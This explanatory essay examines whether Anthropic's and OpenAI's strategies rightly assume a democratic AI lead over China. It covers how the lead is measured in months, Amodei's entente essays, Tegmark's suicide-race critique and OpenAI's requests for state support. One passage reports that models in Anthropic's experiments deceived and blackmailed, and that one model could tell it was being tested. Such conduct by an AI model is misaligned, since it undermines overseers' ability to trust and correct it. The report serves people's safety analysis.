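# The assumption of a democratic AI lead over China in the strategies of Anthropic and OpenAI

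## What a plan built on a democratic lead assumes, and how the lead is measured

Anthropic and OpenAI are American companies that train the large AI models behind the assistants Claude and ChatGPT. Along with Google DeepMind and a few others, they are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models of their day. Both hold that AI could soon become far stronger, and dangerous. They justify building it partly by arguing that the arrival of powerful AI will go better if the United States and allied democracies stay ahead of China while it happens. "Powerful AI" is a term used by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for systems that outdo top human experts in most fields. The democratic lead is the margin, usually given in months, by which AI developers in the democracies are ahead of those in China.

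Chinese developers include large technology firms such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and start-ups such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. Most of them publish their best systems as open-weight models, whose parameters anyone may download, run and alter. Most leading American models are closed, and customers can use them only through a paid service. Chinese models have spread widely because they are open, but they bring in little revenue. China's six leading AI companies together take in about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to *China's AI runs on American chips*, a podcast transcript from the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

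Training an AI model means adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers improve. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips, which then also run the finished model for its users. A developer's computing power, or compute, therefore limits how large a model it can train, how many ideas it can try and how many customers it can serve. American companies design the best AI chips, and since 2022 the US government has used export controls to restrict their sale to China. Higher spending by American companies widens the gap. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Kyle Chan's 2026 testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend in 2026 alone.

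### The six premises

The companies' plan depends on six premises, and any one of them could prove false while the others held.

| Premise | What the plan assumes | What would make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Leading in powerful AI gives decisive military and economic strength. | The advantages of powerful AI arrive so slowly, or spread to rivals so fast, that being first earns little. |
| Stewardship | Democracies will use that strength better than China would. | The governments or companies that hold it turn it against their own citizens, allies or laws. |
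| Feasibility | A lead exists and the leaders can keep it. | Chinese developers draw level despite the controls, by copying, by their own chips or by better methods. |
| State support | Governments will supply the policy and resources that the lead needs. | Washington loosens the controls, leaves data centers short of power or falls out with the developers. |
| Restraint | China will not attack, retaliate decisively or overtake. | Beijing judges an American lead dangerous enough to answer with force, sabotage or a crash programme. |
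| Use of the lead | The leaders will spend the time gained on safety. | Rivalry, at home or with China, uses up the margin and nobody slows down. |

The stewardship assumption is mostly a judgement about institutions, and the restraint assumption is a forecast about one government. Feasibility is measured regularly, which helps explain why so much argument about the plan becomes argument about how many months the lead is.

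Chan's testimony raises doubts about several of these premises. Chinese policymakers, he said, want to use AI in manufacturing, health care and robotics rather than pursue artificial general intelligence. If they are right about where the gains lie, a country could trail at the frontier and still get much of the economic strength that the power premise assumes will go to the leader. On feasibility, Chan credited export controls with slowing Chinese labs in the near term, but thought they might speed up China's own chip industry later. Domestic chips made up nearly 41% of the Chinese AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia had held 90% or more of that market before 2023. On state support, his example was electricity. China added over 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, while American data centers face a growing energy bottleneck, which he wanted public authorities to ease with faster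 permits and grid connections.

The last premise is also weak because nobody has settled how much lead is enough. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead. Zilan Qian quotes him in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* and recounts asking people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough. None had a clear answer. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, drew the opposite conclusion from a lead of similar size. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States is "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". By that reasoning, no month can be spared for safety work, and the United States could keep its lead without using it for its intended purpose.

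### Counting the months

The most common way to measure the lead is to compare the release dates of American and Chinese models with similar benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks, such as competition mathematics or repairs to real software. The analyst takes the best Chinese model, finds the first American model to score as well, and counts the months between the two releases. Because a single test can mislead, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. On that index, every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

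The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. In *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026), it estimated that the model was about eight months behind the frontier. The method comes from the theory of school examinations. Each model *i* has a capability θᵢ, each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. CAISI chose the capabilities and difficulties that best fit the recorded scores, then compared the American and Chinese trend lines over time. On the resulting scale, DeepSeek V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 200 points triple the odds of solving a given task, so GPT-5.5's odds were roughly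 twelve times DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek's published results, on tests it chose itself, implied a lag of only about two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public, so developers could not have practised on them. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in a different programming language, DeepSeek V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI's choice of tests is a good reason to prefer its estimate of eight months, though CAISI is not a neutral evaluator. The NIST announcement of an earlier CAISI evaluation of DeepSeek's models quoted Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that "American AI dominates".

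All these figures measure the time between public releases. A writer for ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, personally estimates that about two months should be added to Epoch's seven, because Anthropic and OpenAI often use their most capable models internally for months while Chinese labs tend to rush theirs out. For example, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic's staff had access to Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before its launch on 7 April, but adds that the February version may have differed from the one launched.

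The gap between open-weight and closed models is separate from the national one but often mistaken for it, because the leading open models, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, again by Epoch AI's index. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, has estimated four to seven months, down from six to ten in 2025. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* cites that range beside the results of cyber tests, while NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before* presents it as a finding about performance in general. In both articles, the range compares open models with closed ones. A strict comparison would count Alibaba's Qwen3-Max among the closed models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b among the open ones.

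### Why the measures disagree

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, then the largest open-weight model, on 16 July 2026. Within days, people could cite its results for almost any view of the lead. The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code* reported that the model ranked first in web-page coding by human preference, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, it solved about 39%, while some American models solved close to 90%.

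Because of this unevenness, an index's estimate of the gap depends on which tests it includes. scaling01 put Kimi K3 about one and a half months behind on the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and about five months behind on Epoch's index, using a preliminary score. Kimi K3 is strong at agent tasks and short coding problems, which make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's method gives more credit for hard tests, so it is a better measure of a lead in powerful AI, while the Artificial Analysis index is closer to measuring everyday usefulness. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi allowed for weaker performance outside benchmarks and guessed that the gap was six months.

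The gap was wide in cyber skills, the ones that most worry governments. In NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the two institutes used a test in which a model must build a working attack from a given software flaw. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% and the leading American models 76.2%. The American models gained full control of the target in 20 of 41 tasks, and Kimi K3 in none. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the American models. The institutes had switched off the American models' safeguards, so the figures compare what the models can do, and a member of the public could get less out of the American ones.

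The size of the lead also depends on whether it is measured backward or forward. The backward gap is how long ago American labs were where Chinese labs are now, and the forward gap is how long Chinese labs will need to reach the current American level. scaling01's trend lines put the backward gap at about six months and the forward gap at about 11, with a Chinese equal of Mythos Preview arriving in March 2027. According to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, Jie Tang, a cofounder of Z.ai, predicted one before the end of 2026, which would make the forward gap less than nine months.

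The lead can also be estimated without tests, by counting chips. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank whose estimate ChinaTalk relays, gives the top American labs roughly 16 times the compute of the Chinese ones, even counting the chips that Chinese labs rent abroad. Based on past returns to compute, IFP expects this to produce a lead of 13 months. It estimates that Chinese labs make up about 6.5 of those months through distillation, the training of a model on the outputs of a stronger one. The remaining lead is close to the lag that Epoch observes, but evidence on distillation is scarce, so the match only weakly supports the estimate. IFP's figures also imply that large changes in compute shift the lead by only a few months. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each doubling is worth the same, a fall in the American advantage from 16 to 8 times would shorten the 13-month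 lead by about three months. Electricity is a poorer guide than chips. Qian grants that cheap electricity helps China run less efficient chips but argues that it cannot replace the advanced chips China lacks, so Chan's power figures are a weaker sign of Chinese strength than they seem.

Measures of adoption disagree about which country leads. Chan reported that Chinese models had overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, yet 80,000 Hours counts more than twice as many weekly users for ChatGPT as monthly users for ByteDance's chatbot. In Transpacifica's *What if the US and China both have 'leads' in AI?*, Graham Webster of Stanford suggests defining a lead as the set of tasks that a skilled user can do with one country's models and not with the other's. Both countries have a lead by this definition, because some users need a strong model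 that they can run on their own machines without anyone's permission. The American lead matters more to the companies' argument, since the power premise is about the most capable systems, but that lead does not stop Chinese models from becoming the world's default.

Measurements from the autumn of 2026 differ as sharply as those from the summer. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state newspaper China Daily on 9 October, put the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A percentage gap in test scores does not correspond to a fixed number of months, and it can shrink because both sides are near the top of the scale. By late November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Artificial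 Analysis had changed its method in the preceding weeks, which accounts for some of the difference. The same article cites an Epoch estimate that GLM-5.3 is six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that tighter limits on rented chips and on distillation could widen the gap to nine months.

### What a month of lead is worth

The value of a lead measured in months depends on how fast models improve. One measure of improvement is the length of task a model can complete, defined as the time a human would need for a task that the model completes in half its attempts. According to scaling01, this length doubles about every four months for software work. If it doubles every *D* months, and Chinese models follow the same curve as American ones but *L* months behind, American models can handle tasks 2^(*L*/*D*) times as long. With a seven-month lead and a four-month doubling time,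 that factor is 2^1.75, or about 3.4, so American models can complete tasks of nearly seven hours when Chinese models are limited to two-hour tasks. If doubling takes seven months, the same lead gives a factor of 2.

| Lead | Factor if task length doubles every 4 months | Factor if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 | 1.5 |
| 7 months | 3.4 | 2 |
| 9 months | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 12 months | 8 | 3.3 |
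| 24 months | 64 | 10.8 |

Doubling the lead squares the factor, so the lead of 12 to 24 months in Anthropic's scenarios for 2028 would be a much larger advantage than the present seven months. A lead can also shrink in months while the factor grows. If the lead fell from seven months to five while the doubling time fell from seven months to four, the factor would rise from 2 to 2.4. thezvi makes this point in writing that "the months are denser now", and Epoch AI found that the best score on its index has risen nearly twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before.

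The index can also be used to convert months into capability. Epoch AI reports that the frontier score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length. At that rate, seven months comes to about 8 points, similar to the distance between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. But 8 points is also the average gap between open and closed models, which Epoch AI puts at four months. Any such conversion is rough because frontier scores move in jumps, and a new release can put the leader far ahead in points only a few months after it passed the follower's level.

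The assumption that both sides follow one curve is disputed. In scaling01's projections, the Chinese line crosses the American one in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never does on Epoch's. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, reportedly told staff that distilling Claude would let them keep closing the gap but hardly surpass Claude, according to the Chinese outlet LatePost, cited in AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap*. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) also objects to the measure, because some Chinese capability is homegrown and some derives from American models and chips, so today's lag does not show what the gap would be if American companies slowed down. ChinaTalk estimates that without American advances to follow, Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind instead of six or seven. At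 a four-month doubling time, that would increase the American lead from a factor of about 3 to about 10.

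## Amodei's entente essays, 2024 to mid-2026

Anthropic's reasons for wanting a democratic lead come mostly from three essays by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), he named the entente strategy, in which a coalition of democracies gains an advantage in powerful AI, shares it with members and denies it to adversaries. He returned to the idea in two essays in the first half of 2026. By then he trusted democracies less and had found a second use for the lead.

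### Winning first, then sharing

Most of the 2024 essay is hopeful. Amodei expected powerful AI to speed up medicine and hoped it would help poor countries grow. He saw no comparable reason for it to favour democracy. He thought it could help either side in a conflict, and that better surveillance and propaganda would particularly suit autocrats. He also recalled that American policymakers had wrongly expected trade to make China more liberal. He therefore argued that democracies needed the upper hand when powerful AI arrived, both to avoid defeat and to prevent abuses inside authoritarian countries.

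The coalition begins by securing its own supply of chips and the machines that make them. It then trains larger models on more compute as fast as it can, while blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to the same hardware. This gives it a clear but perhaps temporary advantage, which it turns into military superiority. Amodei called this the stick. The carrot is an offer to share the benefits of powerful AI with more and more countries if they support the coalition's effort to promote democracy. He compared it to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that offered civilian nuclear technology to other countries. As the coalition grows, its worst adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the competition and accepting the same offer. At best, democracies stay on top in an "eternal 1991", named after the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

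Amodei hoped that the coalition would also provide information and AI services that autocracies could not block, and that an uncensored AI in everyone's pocket would help dissidents bring down dictators. The commentary *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China* notes that the benefits of AI are meant to persuade autocracies to stop competing, and that the same technology is then meant to defeat their censorship. Many Chinese citizens might welcome this bargain, but party leaders would have to accept a technology that, on Amodei's own forecast, tends to weaken governments like theirs.

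Amodei admitted that the plan would be very difficult and would need close cooperation between AI companies and governments. Speed was one of its steps, and the advantage was meant for winning and bargaining. When he set out the plan, he did not claim that a lead would leave time for safety work. His statement on the Paris AI summit of February 2025, which Anthropic published, kept the same aim. He wrote that democracies must lead and that authoritarian countries must not use AI to gain global military dominance.

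### Whom to fear

*The Adolescence of Technology*, the sequel Amodei published in January 2026, is about the dangers of powerful AI. He asks readers to imagine that a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel laureate, appears around 2027 and can take ten cognitive actions for every one that other countries take. If one state's military owned that country, he writes, the others would fare like mice in a war against humans. The owner could use it to run swarms of armed drones, read the world's electronic communications, shape opinion through personal AI companions and plan strategy. Today's autocrats need people to carry out their orders, and those people sometimes refuse. Amodei's central fear is that powerful AI removes this check.

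He then ranked those who might misuse such power by their access to AI, political strength and record of repression. He put the Chinese Communist Party first because China is second only to the United States in AI, is the country most likely to overtake it, and already has a government that runs a high-tech surveillance state, which it has used against the Uyghurs. Democracies with strong AI come second. Laws and customs normally stop their armies and intelligence services from turning on their own citizens, but AI tools need so few operators that officials could get around those safeguards. Undemocratic countries that host large data centers come third. They do not build frontier models, but they could seize the data centers and run the models inside. AI companies come last. They have expertise and users but lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. Amodei acknowledged that this was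 awkward to write as the head of an AI company.

By this ranking, a democracy with powerful AI is more dangerous than an autocracy without it, so democratic government does not guarantee that powerful AI will be used safely. Amodei still wanted to arm democracies with AI, because he thought that only comparable AI could counter an autocracy's drones, cyberattacks and propaganda. He proposed that democracies use AI for national defence except in ways that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He ruled out mass surveillance and mass propaganda at home. He thought autonomous weapons and AI strategists had legitimate uses, so he asked for caution and oversight, and warned above all against letting a handful of people command a drone army without anyone else's cooperation.

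Amodei argued that existing US law does not rule out mass surveillance with AI. He wrote that the government could probably record every conversation in public places without violating the constitution, and could then use AI to infer most citizens' loyalties from the recordings. He wanted new civil liberties legislation, perhaps even a constitutional amendment, and an international taboo on the worst uses of AI, some of which he thought should count as crimes against humanity.

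### Time for care

Amodei proposed addressing AI that acts against its makers' wishes through better training, research into the inner workings of models, monitoring with public disclosure of problems, and laws that begin by requiring transparency. These technical and domestic remedies don't require a lead over China. To counter autocracy, his first proposal is to refuse to sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centers to the Chinese government, because he regards chips and chipmaking tools as the greatest bottleneck to powerful AI. He connected the two problems only near the end of the essay, where he conceded that taking time to build AI safely is in "genuine tension" with the need for democracies to stay ahead.

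Amodei saw no way to resolve the tension by agreement. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple, so if one company holds back, others will build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies stopped, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody could enforce a promise to stop. He made an exception for biological weapons, where he thought countries might agree on restraint because even dictatorships do not want massive bioterrorist attacks.

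Amodei proposes denying autocracies chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then reach powerful AI a few years later than they otherwise would, and democracies could use that buffer to build more carefully while still winning comfortably. He adds in a footnote that a delay of more than a few years is impossible, because by then China will be making its own chips. Within the democracies, a common legal framework would restrain the race between companies. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, found the essay entirely consistent with Amodei's previous statements. That is true of his aims, but in 2024 he presented the advantage as a source of military strength and bargaining power, and now he also presented it as a way to gain time.

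Any time the coalition spends on safety shortens its lead. If it were three years ahead, it could spend one year on safety and keep a two-year lead. With the present lead of about seven months, it could spend only about a month if it wanted to stay half a year ahead. The strategy therefore depends on whether a buffer of "a few years" is realistic. Amodei based that figure on his view that China was several years behind in producing advanced chips in quantity, but the gap between models is much smaller. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 13 months of lead for a 16-fold advantage in compute, a two-year lead would take about 170 times the compute of Chinese labs, and a three-year lead about 2,000 times.

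Amodei could answer that the present lead reflects weak controls, since US policymakers had, as he complained, largely rejected his advice. Tighter controls might well lengthen the lead, but on the Institute for Progress's figures they would have to be extraordinarily tight to extend it to years. Laws would also have to oblige companies to use the buffer. Amodei expected the commercial race to make safety work steadily harder to prioritise and concluded that only legislation could solve this. A lead would therefore produce caution only if governments both withheld the chips and regulated their own companies. He turned the buffer into a more definite proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier* in September 2026.

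### The terms of membership

By June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had shown that frontier models could threaten computer networks on a national scale. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argued that transparency laws were no longer enough. He wanted independent testers to examine the most powerful models, much as aviation authorities examine aircraft. He also wanted governments to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable cyber, biological or loss-of-control risks, or that could speed up these risks by automating AI research. The coalition of democracies, to which he gave six tasks, would then extend these rules across borders.

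| Task | What members would do |
|---|---|
| Supply chain | Share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with each other, and deny them to adversaries |
| Safety | Set compatible testing standards, and work together against terrorists who misuse AI |
| Benefits | Spread AI's economic gains, for instance by harmonising the approval of AI-designed medicines |
| Defence | Produce enough drones, cyberdefences and secure compute to protect one another |
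| Repression | Reject AI-powered tyranny, and adopt legal safeguards for their own citizens |
| Economy | Coordinate their response if AI destroys many jobs |

Under Amodei's proposal, democracies would join the coalition first. Countries that are "less naturally aligned" could then join if they met its standards, and ideally the whole world would eventually join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

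In 2024, countries were to receive AI's benefits in return for helping to promote democracy. The new terms concern how governments behave, above all how they treat their citizens, so a monarchy or a one-party state could in principle qualify. The plan no longer includes the "eternal 1991" or "scaling quickly" as a step, and a government with the power to block a dangerous model could slow its own side down. Between January and June, Amodei also moved from scepticism about most kinds of agreement to proposing a coalition open to everyone, though adversaries would still get no chips until they joined.

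The new terms also leave out the January essay's claim that the lead is a buffer that allows time for careful work. Amodei tied safety to testing rules and the lead to military and economic power, and he did not say what should happen if enforcing the rules made the coalition lose its lead.

The promise of full authority at home is hard to reconcile with the ban on repression. Each member sets its own surveillance laws, yet membership depends on those laws, and the essay names nobody to judge whether a member has broken the condition. A strict judge would exclude useful partners, including some with the money and electricity for large data centers, while a lenient one might let the coalition give frontier chips to the kind of government that Amodei ranked third among the dangers in January.

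### What three years would buy

To illustrate the power premise, Amodei writes in the June essay that a nation with powerful AI facing one without it, or even one three years behind, could be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. He imagines 100 million AI geniuses, with 10 million each assigned to military strategy, drone manufacture and weapons research, and others to intelligence and science.

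Three years is about five times the seven-month average lag of Chinese models, but the difference in capability is much more than fivefold. If task length doubles every four months, a three-year lead multiplies it by 512 and a seven-month lead by 3.4. When Chinese models could manage two-hour tasks, American models three years ahead would manage tasks of about 1,000 hours, or half a working year. If task length doubles every seven months, the factor for three years falls to about 35. Either way, the Marines example is little help in judging a lead of the present size. A seven-month lead would give a factor of 512 only if task length doubled every three weeks and a few days, instead of every four months.

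To explain why progress might accelerate like that, Amodei wrote in January that AI was already writing much of Anthropic's code and might be only a year or two from building its successor without human help. Whoever reached that point first could use each generation to design the next and might gain a permanent lead. At that point, a lead of a few months could matter more than a three-year lead at any other time. The power premise depends heavily on this possibility, but his evidence was a trend inside one company, and he did not estimate how fast the lead would grow.

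Amodei's writing also gives reasons to expect less from a lead. He has suggested that powerful AI could compress a century of scientific and economic progress into a decade. At that rate, a three-year lead would equal about 30 years of ordinary progress, and a seven-month lead about six. An army 30 years out of date would be at a serious disadvantage, but a much smaller one than that of the swordsmen, who were more than four centuries behind the Marines.

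In 2024 Amodei listed factors that limit even very high intelligence, including slow physical experiments, missing data and the time it takes to build hardware. He gave the example of an air force short of planes, which gains little by hiring more pilots. Similarly, ten million geniuses working on drones would need factories, materials and tests before they could produce any. A country behind in AI but strong in industry would keep part of its military strength until the leader's factories could produce the new designs.

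Nuclear weapons are a further limit, since a country that can destroy its attacker may be safe however capable the attacker's AI is. Amodei considered this in January and was unsure. He thought powerful AI might find nuclear submarines, deceive the people who operate the weapons or disable the satellites that detect launches, and that the stakes were too high to assume it could not. That is a good reason to strengthen the deterrent, as he recommended, but it does not establish that the country leading in AI could defeat a rival's deterrent. A government that doubted its deterrent might also act before the lead became decisive. *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, is more dismissive and compares talk of a machine that overturns the balance of power to religious prophecy of the end times. The comparison fits Amodei poorly, since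 in 2024 he rejected the idea of an instant transformation. The limits he listed himself are a more serious problem for his argument.

### Whether democracies would use the power well

The power and stewardship premises are harder to defend together than separately. As AI makes a government stronger, the government needs fewer people to obey it, and its courts, officials and soldiers become less able to restrain it. Amodei used this mechanism to explain why AI would make autocracies worse, but it also applies to democracies. He noted in January that safeguards against abuse were already eroding in some democracies, and likened armed democracies to an immune system that protects the body but can also attack it.

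Amodei wanted to repair the safeguards by law, and by June he had proposed specific measures. He wanted courts and legislatures to oversee autonomous weapons, perhaps through an "off switch" controlled by judges or a legal panel, and said governments should never use these weapons against their own people. He also wanted to stop the state from buying citizens' data from private companies and analysing it in bulk, and to give anyone facing government action AI at least as capable as the government's. These proposals are sensible, but most are not yet law, and American agencies can still buy such data. The United States, without which the coalition could hardly exist, would therefore fall short of at least one standard that Amodei wanted members to meet.

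Amodei wrote in June that Congress can take several years to act, and that in that time AI can go from an amusing toy to a country of geniuses. If he is right about the speed, the weapons will arrive before the laws meant to control them, and the stewardship premise will depend on officials' habits and companies' contracts.

Critics quoted by The Decoder doubted that Anthropic was in a position to enforce the rule. They pointed to its $200 million contract with the Pentagon and its partnership with Palantir, a data-analysis company that helps US immigration authorities track migrants. Others accused it of spreading fear to limit competition. Neither criticism shows that the rule is wrong, but both show how much depends on who interprets it. A company and a government that both claim to be defending democracy could easily disagree about what counts as "more like our autocratic adversaries".

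The premise can still hold in a modest form, which requires only that democracies would use the power better than the Chinese government would. Amodei could point to elections, independent courts and a free press, which give citizens some chance of reversing an abuse. But these checks weaken if AI lets rulers do without the public's cooperation, and they protect foreigners much less than citizens. Amodei supported helping democratic intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", which would affect people who have no vote in those democracies.

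### A race with no winner

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who works on AI safety, attacked the strategy in the month it appeared. *The Hopium Wars* (2024) distinguishes an arms race, whose winner ends up better off than the loser, from a suicide race, in which both sides lose if either one finishes. Tegmark put the race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) in the second category, defining AGI as AI able to do essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as a human. He believes developers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it, so in his view it matters little which country builds it first.

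Tegmark gave several reasons for the belief. Expert forecasts of AGI had shortened from decades to years, while there was no sign that work on control would be finished soon. Most of what companies called alignment trained models not to say harmful things, which might not change any goals the models had. The first AGI would probably combine language models with memory, code and other tools, and research on controlling such hybrids had hardly begun. He challenged anyone who disagreed to publish a plan, and rejected secrecy as an excuse because even a company that lost the race would want the winner's system to be under control. He also thought a Western race would virtually guarantee a Chinese one, and that both sides would then cut corners on safety.

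Amodei and Tegmark disagree partly about probabilities. Let *p* be the chance that the first powerful AI escapes control if the democracies race, and *r* the amount racing adds to that chance. Let *q* be the amount racing adds to the democracies' chance of being first, *G* the difference in value between a democratic win and a Chinese one, and *D* the loss if AI escapes control. Racing is worthwhile only if *q*(1 − *p*)*G* is greater than *rD*. Suppose that racing raises the democracies' chance of being first by 50 percentage points and that a Chinese win would be a tenth as bad as losing control. If *p* is 10%, racing is worthwhile only if it adds less than 4.5 percentage points to the risk of losing control. If *p* is 90%, it must add less than half a point. A commenter on Tegmark's post also identified the central question as whether loss of control is more likely and worse than permanent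 authoritarianism.

The numbers are only illustrations, but they show where the replies in Amodei's later essays matter. He disputes a high *p*. In January he argued that models inherit a wide range of humanlike characters from their training data, so the theory that they must come to seek power is too tidy and has not held up in practice. He also thinks *G* is enormous, because he fears a worldwide totalitarian dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. On *r*, he relies on the buffer, arguing that a coalition far enough ahead could race without cutting corners.

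Amodei conceded a good deal to Tegmark. In Anthropic's own laboratory experiments, models had deceived and blackmailed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 could tell that it was being tested, which makes good results less reassuring. Rival AI systems might not keep one another in check, because companies train them by similar methods that could fail in the same way. His goal for 2026 was a Claude that "almost never" violated the spirit of its constitution, the document of values that Anthropic trains it to follow. Tegmark wanted AGI to meet a numerical safety standard like the one for jet engines, which must have less than a 0.0001% chance of failing per hour of use. Amodei's case against inevitable catastrophe is persuasive, but it supports uncertainty about *p* rather than a low figure.

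Tegmark's alternative was to build "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, and to keep anything uncontrollable off the market until its makers proved it safe. The United States and China would each adopt such standards in their own interest, as they did for medicines and aircraft, and would later press other countries to follow. One reader of his post objected that he had just renamed safe AI, and another that a harmless assistant could still help someone build a dangerous system. He replied that a system without a quantitative guarantee of control would not meet the standard. The plan therefore works only if governments can tell in advance which systems are controllable, a problem he said nobody had solved, or if they ban a great many systems.

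Amodei's objection to any such plan is that China would not stop. But Tegmark expected each government to restrain its own companies out of fear for itself, rather than relying on Beijing to keep a promise to Washington, and Amodei accepted that logic for biological weapons. An AI that escaped human control would threaten the Communist Party just as surely as a pandemic would. It is less clear whether Chinese leaders believe in that danger strongly enough to give up the military and economic gains, and Amodei's essays offer little evidence either way.

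Dividing states into democracies to be armed and autocracies to be contained could feed the rivalry even if the technology proved controllable. It gives Chinese leaders a reason to race whatever they think of the technology, because losing would threaten their rule as well as their influence. Amodei's January essay strengthened that reason by suggesting that autocracy may be a form of government people cannot accept once powerful AI exists. But he also wrote that he bore China no animus and that its people were the most likely victims of their government's AI. He ranked democracies as the second danger, which shows that he does not consider them safe either.

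The June terms are Amodei's most practical answer, since they let a country join the coalition by changing what it does with AI. China would have to dismantle much of its surveillance state, and in the meantime the coalition would keep withholding chips and building weapons. Amodei did not say which steps would bring which benefits, or whether partial reform would count, so a Chinese government willing to make some of the changes could not know what it would get in return.

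## OpenAI's case for American-led AI and government support

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called for a democratic lead in AI three months before Amodei published his first essay on the entente. In a Washington Post article of July 2024, he called control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and said he wanted the United States to lead a coalition, according to Ma's *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure 'democratic AI'* (2024). His four proposals, listed in The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future*, were tighter security, more physical infrastructure, a coherent trade diplomacy for AI and new models for global norms. The day before the article appeared, he complained in an interview with Axios that he did not see "the level of seriousness that this warrants" (*Altman urges U.S. action to beat China in AI race*, 2024).

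Amodei's essays mainly explain what a lead would be for. OpenAI wrote mostly to officials, and it usually combined its arguments for the lead with requests to the government. Its documents therefore show what the premise of state support requires in practice.

### The requests

OpenAI compared AI with the car in *AI in America* (2025), the Economic Blueprint it published a week before President Trump took office. Britain had some of the first cars but stunted the industry with an 1865 law that required someone to walk ahead of each car with a red flag. American governments built better roads and then a national highway system. OpenAI wanted Washington to help the AI industry in the same way.

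Chris Lehane, who runs OpenAI's global affairs, signed the later requests. On 13 March 2025, he sent the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy a long list of proposals for the administration's AI Action Plan (Lehane, 2025). His second letter to the office, dated 27 October, concentrated on electricity and manufacturing (Lehane, 2025). On 26 May 2026, he wrote to the leaders of both parties in Congress about "strategic compute", a ready supply of chips, data centers, power and technical staff under government control (Lehane, 2026).

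| Document | What OpenAI asked the state for | What it said would happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post article, July 2024 | Security, infrastructure, trade diplomacy and global norms | Authoritarian AI could prevail |
| Economic Blueprint, January 2025 | Purchase commitments and credit support for AI infrastructure; more federal spending on power lines; fast-permit zones; relief from state laws for companies that cooperate on testing | $175 billion in global funds would go to projects backed by China |
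| Submission of March 2025 | Relief from state laws; freedom to train on copyrighted work; government purchases and guarantees; tax credits and loans; priority orders for turbines and transformers | A lead that is "not wide and is narrowing" could disappear |
| Letter of October 2025 | 100 gigawatts (GW) of new power capacity a year; a manufacturing tax credit for data centers; grants, loans and guarantees for manufacturers; a reserve of copper, aluminum and rare earths | A shortage of electricity would cost the United States its AI advantage |
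| Letter of May 2026 | A government-controlled supply of compute | Cyber defenders would still be preparing for the last jump in AI capability when the next one came |

OpenAI gave large figures for the opportunity and the threat but never estimated what its requests would cost taxpayers. The tax credit alone could be expensive. Stargate, the data center programme that OpenAI's June energy proposals called a strategic capability for national security (OpenAI, 2025), has a budget of $500 billion. If all that spending qualified, every ten percentage points of credit would cost taxpayers $50 billion.

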